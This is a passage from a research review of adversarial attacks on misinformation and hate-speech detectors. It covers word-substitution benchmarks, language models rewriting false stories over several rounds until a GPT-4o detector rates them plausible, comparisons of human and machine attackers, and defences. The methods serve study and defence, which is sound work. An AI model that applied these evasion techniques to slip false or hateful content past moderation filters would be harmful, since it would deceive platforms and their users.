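Invented claims raise a different problem. Kim and Allan's claim that a Spanish town is larger than an Indian state is easy to label, but nobody would spread it. A detector that fails on it may misjudge geographic claims and still catch the falsehoods that circulate. A plausible invented claim may be hard to check, because it has never circulated and no fact-checker has written about it.

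Starting from real claims would help, as it did for the hate speech writers, but few of the claims in fact-checkers' archives are true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) counts 214,646 fact-checked claims, of which 76.3% were false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. Developers would have to take most of their true claims from elsewhere. A detector could then learn to tell the sources apart, as the classifier in the COVID-19 game seems to have done.

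### When looking it up makes a label worse

Searching for evidence can mislead a validator. In one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments, Americans rated a false or misleading article, searched online for evidence and rated it again. Of those who had rated it correctly at first, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false or misleading". The effect of searching was about as large when other people judged the same articles three to five months later, after corrections had had more time to appear.

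One explanation is that search engines return poor sources when people use the distinctive wording of a false story. One article in the study warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". Searches with "engineered" before "famine" returned at least one unreliable source 63% of the time, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none. Trained validators should do better than survey respondents, but they run the same risk if they search for a phrase copied from the writer's text.

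### What a text-writing task leaves out

A platform can observe more than the words of a post. Facebook's models selected the articles in Allen and colleagues' study using signals such as comments expressing disbelief, users' reports of false news and whether a page had shared misinformation before. The selection also favoured articles that had spread widely. Coordination is another signal that isn't visible in a single post. If 500 new accounts post the same sentence within an hour, the pattern is suspicious even when the sentence looks harmless.

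A post can make a false claim by pairing a picture with the wrong caption. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood captioned "our high street this morning" is misinformation if it shows another town. Snopes has a "miscaptioned" rating for such posts. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark that includes images, scores the authenticity and context of the media separately from the truth of the claim.

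Developers could ask writers to make up a publisher, a follower count or a record of shares. These details would reflect the writers' ideas about what a suspicious account looks like, and the detector would learn those ideas.

Leaving out the source has some advantages. In Allen and colleagues' study, naming the publisher only slightly increased agreement between ordinary people and fact-checkers. They also note that a publisher's articles vary in quality and that people distrust outlets they don't know, which penalises accurate new ones. A text-only task makes the detector rely on the claim itself. But the detector's fooling rate describes only one part of a moderation system, and the whole system could do better or worse.

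### How much the proposed repairs would fix

Expert validators know more, but they still miss errors. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the others. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so the score mostly reflects errors that the experts missed. The written guidelines should also specify how strictly to read a phrase such as "most states", because expertise doesn't settle that.

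Attaching evidence to each label seems to help more. Huang and colleagues had the same experts review verdicts from AI systems, along with the reasons and evidence for them, and change a label only when the new case was stronger. After three rounds of review, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. A second look alone doesn't seem to explain this, because in the first review the experts corrected none of the errors they shared with the AI system. The dataset of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work to build, or at least 25 minutes per claim, which is several times as long as a verified example took in Adversarial NLI.

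If writers attached evidence to their claims, as in FoolMeTwice, they would take on some of the validators' work of finding it. But writers could choose a one-sided source, so validators would still have to look for evidence against the label.

Dated labels solve the vaccine problem if the detector also receives the date of the post. Wilde and colleagues gave their experts the date of each AI answer so that they could judge it by what was known at the time. When new evidence appears, as in the DMX case, someone still has to recheck the claim and update its label if necessary. Huang and colleagues keep numbered versions of their labels so that each score refers to a particular version.

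An "unverifiable" label removes the need to guess, but people have to agree on when to use it, and Kim and Allan and the FEVER 2.0 checkers did not. Written definitions may help. Two annotators who checked 250 scientific claims for Qiu and colleagues chose the same main label 94.4% of the time. When both found the evidence insufficient, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time, so the label seems more reliable without subtypes.

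*TSVer* (2025), a dataset of claims about statistics, has an additional label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which suits some statements that are accurate but misleading. It reports substantial agreement on its labels (kappa = 0.77). However, its 304 claims came from fact-checking sites, so professionals had already judged them worth checking.

Recording disagreement is the easiest of these fixes. Developers can keep every validator's answer and count a text as a fooling example only if nearly all validators support its label. Aslett and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their analysis using only articles whose majority verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. A strict rule would narrow the dataset, however. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers were unanimous on only half the articles, and since they agreed less about politics, the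 rule would probably remove political claims more often than others. Unanimous validators can also be wrong, especially if they all rely on the same search results.

### Publishing texts that evade detection

Sharing the data lets other researchers check the labels and train better detectors, but it also shows people who spread harmful content what gets past a filter. Vidgen and colleagues considered this risk before releasing their hate speech data. They thought misuse was unlikely because they had reported no new kinds of weakness and the dataset was too small to train a powerful generator of hate speech.

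That argument is weaker for reworded falsehoods, which people could post as they are. The risk also depends on the target model. If anyone can download the detector, they can test their own texts on it, so publishing texts that fooled it adds little risk. If the target is a platform's private system, the published texts reveal weaknesses that outsiders would otherwise have to find by trial and error, perhaps losing accounts in the process.

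Retraining the target detector before publishing the data would fix some of its weaknesses, but other platforms' detectors may share them, much as RoBERTa shared most of BERT's failures in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment. If everything stayed private, though, outsiders could not find the label errors, which are concentrated among the examples that fooled the detector. A project could publish its guidelines and a sample of texts that its retrained detector now catches, and give the full dataset, with the evidence and every validator's answer, to researchers who apply for it.

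## Language models as writers and as targets

Human writing makes adversarial collection slow and expensive, and programs can now do much of it. Some programs search for a small edit that changes a detector's answer. Others have a language model rewrite the whole text, or suggest drafts that a person can accept, change or ignore. Human writers are therefore worth their cost only if they find failures that programs miss or produce better training data. Language models are also increasingly used as the detectors.

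### Automatic search for small edits

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. They ran eight attack programs against detectors for four tasks. Most of the programs replace words or characters until the detector's answer changes. One detector classified a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. On the 26th attempt, an attack program changed "Despite" to "Given", and the detector no longer classified the sentence as propaganda.

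The BODEGA score gives credit for fooling the detector only to the extent that the text stays the same:

$$\text{score}=\text{changed}\times\text{meaning}\times\text{characters}$$

The first term is 1 if the detector's answer changed and 0 otherwise. The second is a language model's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The third measures similarity in characters, as 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. On the fact-checking task, the best program changed the answer for 83% of texts, with average similarities of 0.72 in meaning and 0.95 in characters, so its score was about 0.83 × 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.57.

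| Task | Texts | Answers changed by the best program | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | Whole news articles | 90% | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | Sentences from news articles | 84% | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking | FEVER claims with their evidence | 83% | 0.57 |
| Rumours | Twitter threads about breaking news | 62% | 0.25 |

The fact-checking result probably overstates the danger, because the programs could edit the evidence as well as the claim.

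Larger detectors were not reliably harder to fool. The next table gives the best score against each detector when the program had to get the detector to accept a text it had correctly flagged. Gemma is a family of open language models from Google, and the versions here have 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Small recurrent network | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
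| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was the hardest to fool on three of the four tasks. On fact-checking, the larger Gemma model had a higher F1 than BERT on unaltered texts (0.97 against 0.94), but the best attack on Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

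BODEGA's weak point is its automatic estimate of whether an edit preserves meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring edits for each task, all against the weakest detector, and judged that 82.5% kept enough of the original meaning. A less selective check found that far fewer edits did. In 2024 the organisers of CheckThat!, a fact-checking competition, ran a contest on BODEGA's tasks and had people judge a sample of the entries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, which changed the detector's answer for 97% of texts. The judges found that 7% of its sampled texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that 11% kept their meaning in the entry with the best automatic scores.

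All of the judged BeamAttack texts came from the fact-checking task, where BeamAttack's automatic meaning score was above 0.8. A one-word change can reverse a short claim while leaving most of its words intact. BeamAttack picked words that a language model predicted would fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits. If validators accepted only texts that kept their meaning, the verified fooling rate would be about 7%. Some of the claims that changed meaning may still have had the right label, since a false claim can change and remain false, but someone would have to check the facts again.

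### Language models that rewrite whole texts

A language model can change a claim's structure and style as well as its words. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) used such rewrites in *CAMOUFLAGE* against four evidence-based systems, with an average success rate of 46.92%.

In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) gave GPT-4o 431 true NBC News stories from March 2024 and told it to introduce believable errors. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as the detector, searched an archive of that month's news, rated how plausible each false story was and explained what seemed wrong. The first copy then used the explanation to revise the story. This cycle ran for six rounds, and the detector stayed the same throughout.

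The researchers removed 29 faulty pairs and measured how well detectors separated the other 402 false stories from the true ones. The figures below give the percentage chance that GPT-4o rated a random true story as more plausible than a random false one, so guessing would give 50.

| What the detector could search | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| The news archive | 82.4 | 64.9 |
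| Google | 93.1 | 86.1 |

Retrieval made far more difference than the six rounds of rewriting. Without it, the detector was close to guessing from the start, because the events were more recent than its training data. The rewriting did the most damage to the detector that used the archive, the same detector that had supplied the explanations. People could still refute the false stories, since those with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 correctly.

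One story was about low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election. The writing model first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, which the detector flagged because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the story was about Iran again but gave the wrong day for the vote and the wrong cause for earlier protests. The detector mentioned both problems in its explanation but still rated the story 9.17 out of 10 for plausibility.

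The false versions of these stories averaged 53 words and the true ones 41, so a detector trained on them could learn to rely on length, a superficial cue, as Haroon's detector did with Urdu news.

Chen and colleagues had turned to new stories because claims from fact-checking sites no longer seemed a good test. They ran language models without retrieval on thousands of claims from Snopes and PolitiFact. On Snopes, GPT-4o did almost perfectly on old claims and worse on claims newer than its training data, and giving it Google search results made up most of the difference, as one would expect from a model that relies on knowledge. But on PolitiFact, the models did better on recent claims than on old ones, even when the recent claims were newer than the models.

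Knowledge of the facts can't explain that improvement, because RoBERTa, which has much less knowledge, showed the same trend after fine-tuning. The trend also persisted when the researchers removed the speaker and date and paraphrased the claims, so the cue isn't a name or a particular phrase. After reading examples, they concluded that recent false claims were more sensational and less tied to checkable records. Implausibility is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a detector that depends on it will miss false claims that sound plausible and flag surprising claims that are true. Without retrieval, GPT-4o gave low ratings to some accurate NBC reports, including one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign.

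### People helped by a model

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested whether suggestions from a model would make human writers more productive. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages to fool a question-answering model. Some could ask an assistant for a suggested question, which they could edit or ignore. In the assisted versions below, the researchers had trained the assistant on questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and it offered the suggestions that the target model answered worst first.

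| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Verified fooling rate | Time per verified fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

With both kinds of suggestion, the fooling rate was five times as high and each success took about a seventh of the time. The assistant still depended on human writing, because it had learned from earlier human attacks.

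The extra successes also did not make the data better for every purpose. Bartolo and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 questions from each setting. On a set of outside datasets, the model trained on unassisted adversarial questions scored an F1 of 58.8, and none of the assisted settings beat it. Training on the questions with the highest fooling rates gave about 55. On tests that people had written to fool BERT, however, assistance raised F1 from 34.2 to as much as 40.3.

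Models trained on questions written without a target model or an assistant scored only 52.0 on the outside datasets. This conflicts with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that training on standard questions usually gave better results on outside material. One possible reason is that fewer than 2% of the unassisted adversarial questions fooled the model, so the training set consisted almost entirely of failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues found that keeping only the successful attempts caused most of the drop in performance. The newer study also had validators check every question.

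Nobody seems to have tested a similar assistant for misinformation, although the winning FEVER 2.0 entry combined generated and handwritten claims. An assistant that finds evidence might save more time than one that suggests wording, because checking facts takes so long.

### People and programs compared

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues also ran four attack programs on the 170 film reviews that their crowdworkers had reworded. Both the crowdworkers and the programs could only replace single words.

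| Attacker | Fooled the model | Successes that kept the sentiment | Average queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |

TextFooler fooled the classifier more often than people did and was better at preserving sentiment, and raters found no clear difference in how natural the successful texts sounded. Among successes that preserved the sentiment, people needed far fewer queries. That matters to an outsider who might lose an account after a few rejected posts, but much less to developers, who can easily query their own detector thousands of times.

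Replacing single words is awkward for people. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite whole texts to fool a classifier. The classifier had been trained to tell true accounts of personal experiences from invented ones and was 78% accurate. The researchers used only texts that it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. People and Llama each had up to ten tries per text and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

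| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama was much better than the human writers at disguising inventions. It also needed fewer tries to reach its best version, an average of 2.4 compared with 4.2 for the human writers, and it kept closer to the original story. Raters judged whether each rewrite fitted a summary of the original. Llama's rewrites fitted about as well as the originals did. The human rewrites fitted less well, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293.

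People were far better at the opposite task. To make an account look invented, they removed sensory detail and added words about thinking. They did the reverse to make one look true. Llama's changes were larger but made the text look truer whatever the goal. Even when the researchers asked it for a plain paraphrase without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented accounts passed as true.

This suggests that human writers could help misinformation work by writing true texts that a detector is likely to misclassify as false. A training set needs such texts, just as hate speech detectors needed acceptable texts that looked hateful. If language models are bad at writing them, a collection produced entirely by machine would be one-sided and could increase false alarms. The evidence is thin because it comes from one classifier and one open model with simple instructions, and because an invented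 memory is quite different from a false public claim.

Programs also tend to produce variations on what they start with. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, measured this on Google's Perspective. They sorted toxic comments into five types, such as threats and insults, and gave each program only comments that lacked one of the types. An attack counted as a discovery if it fooled Perspective and belonged to the missing type. One program fooled Perspective 35% to 48% of the time, but the best method based on prompting a language model made a discovery in only about 5% of attempts.

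Lal and colleagues did not give people the same task, so their result doesn't show that people would do better. Human writers' examples can lack variety too. The hate speech writers used few emoji until Kirk and colleagues required them, and someone could give a language model the same instruction.

Another way to compare writers is to train detectors on their work. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) did this with contrast pairs for hate speech and sexism. People had written some of the altered texts, including those from Vidgen and colleagues' project, and three programs generated the rest. Detectors trained on the human edits did best on hate speech from other sources, and those trained on ChatGPT's edits came a close second. For sexism, detectors trained on a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

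The weaker programs often changed too little to reverse the label. One turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into a sentence about "female managers teachers", which is no less sexist. The comparison also favoured the human edits, because earlier researchers had removed the invalid ones, while Sen and colleagues assumed that every machine edit had reversed the label. Some of the human advantage may have come from removing invalid edits. Current models should also make fewer of these mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023.

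### Language models as detectors in 2026

Frontier models judge claims very accurately when they have the right evidence, as Claude Fable 5 did with scientific tables and figures. Finding that evidence for a new claim is harder to test. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) disguised false headlines as requests to translate a text, summarise it or answer a multiple-choice question. They report that Llama 3.1 8B detected the falsehoods poorly by itself but accurately when it could search a collection of known false headlines. The collection included the test headlines, so the test showed that the system can recognise a known false headline in a new format, but did not measure how well it judges new ones.

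Unlike fine-tuned classifiers, prompted detectors give answers that also depend on how their instructions are worded. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) warns that minor rephrasing can cause large swings in accuracy on identical claims, but it is summarising earlier research, so the problem may be smaller in the newest models. In adversarial collection, an example that fools a prompted detector might therefore expose a flaw in the prompt, which developers could fix without retraining the model.

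Superficial cues still mislead detectors, and machine writing has added new ones. Lai describes earlier research in which detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, and also misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Such a detector would wrongly flag the work of honest writers who use a language model for editing.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that two open models, when asked for misinformation, used vague phrases such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months" about once or twice per paragraph, but did not use them in neutral texts on the same topics. The sample was small, with at most 34 false texts per model and topic. Vagueness makes a claim harder to check, but an accurate report can also cite "local officials". A detector trained mostly on machine-written falsehoods could learn to treat these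 phrases as evidence of falsehood, and a person could evade it by inventing a name and a date.

Hate speech remains difficult to detect when its meaning is implied. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much companies pay people to look for such failures. Lal and colleagues, working at Google, write that developers repair safety classifiers either with data from costly red teaming or with failures found after release. There seems to be no public account of a laboratory or platform paying people to attack its misinformation detector.

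### Training on machine-written attacks

Training a detector on attacks from one program may not protect it from attacks by another. Fazla and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT detector with a RoBERTa detector trained on adversarial examples. They attacked both with BERT-ATTACK, an older program that replaces words, and with their own program, BeamAttack. The table shows how often each attack changed each detector's answer.

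| Task | BERT-ATTACK on BERT | BERT-ATTACK on trained RoBERTa | BeamAttack on BERT | BeamAttack on trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 96% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 32% | 98% | 97% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Rumours | 44% | 41% | 80% | 87% |

The older attack worked much less often against the trained detector on two tasks, while the newer one worked about as well as before. The two detectors also differ in design, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Human judges found that most of BeamAttack's fact-checking texts had changed or lost their meaning, and nearly all of those texts were attacks on the trained detector. The detector may therefore have been right to change its answer in some of the attacks counted as successes.

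*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) reports better results in a related task, detecting machine-written text. With 32 training examples and a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector trained on machine-made attacks caught 99.97% of machine-written texts, compared with 84.38% for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. With 64 examples, both detectors caught nearly all of them, so on this test the attacks mainly made up for a shortage of data.

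Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combine training on attacks with a defence that runs when a post arrives. A language model rewrites the post several times, several detectors score every version, and the system takes a weighted average. Suppose a disguised threat gets a harm score of 0.2, but four rewrites get 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the five scores average 0.64, so the system flags the post despite the disguise. The researchers report better accuracy under attack in detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

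This defence assumes that rewriting removes the disguise without adding another, and AdSent relies on a similar assumption when it neutralises an article's tone. The assumption can fail. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, a plain paraphrase made more than a third of the invented accounts look true, while the detectors in the research that Lai describes tended to label paraphrased real news as fake. Before relying on such a defence, developers would need to measure how paraphrasing alone changes their detector's classification of both true and false texts.
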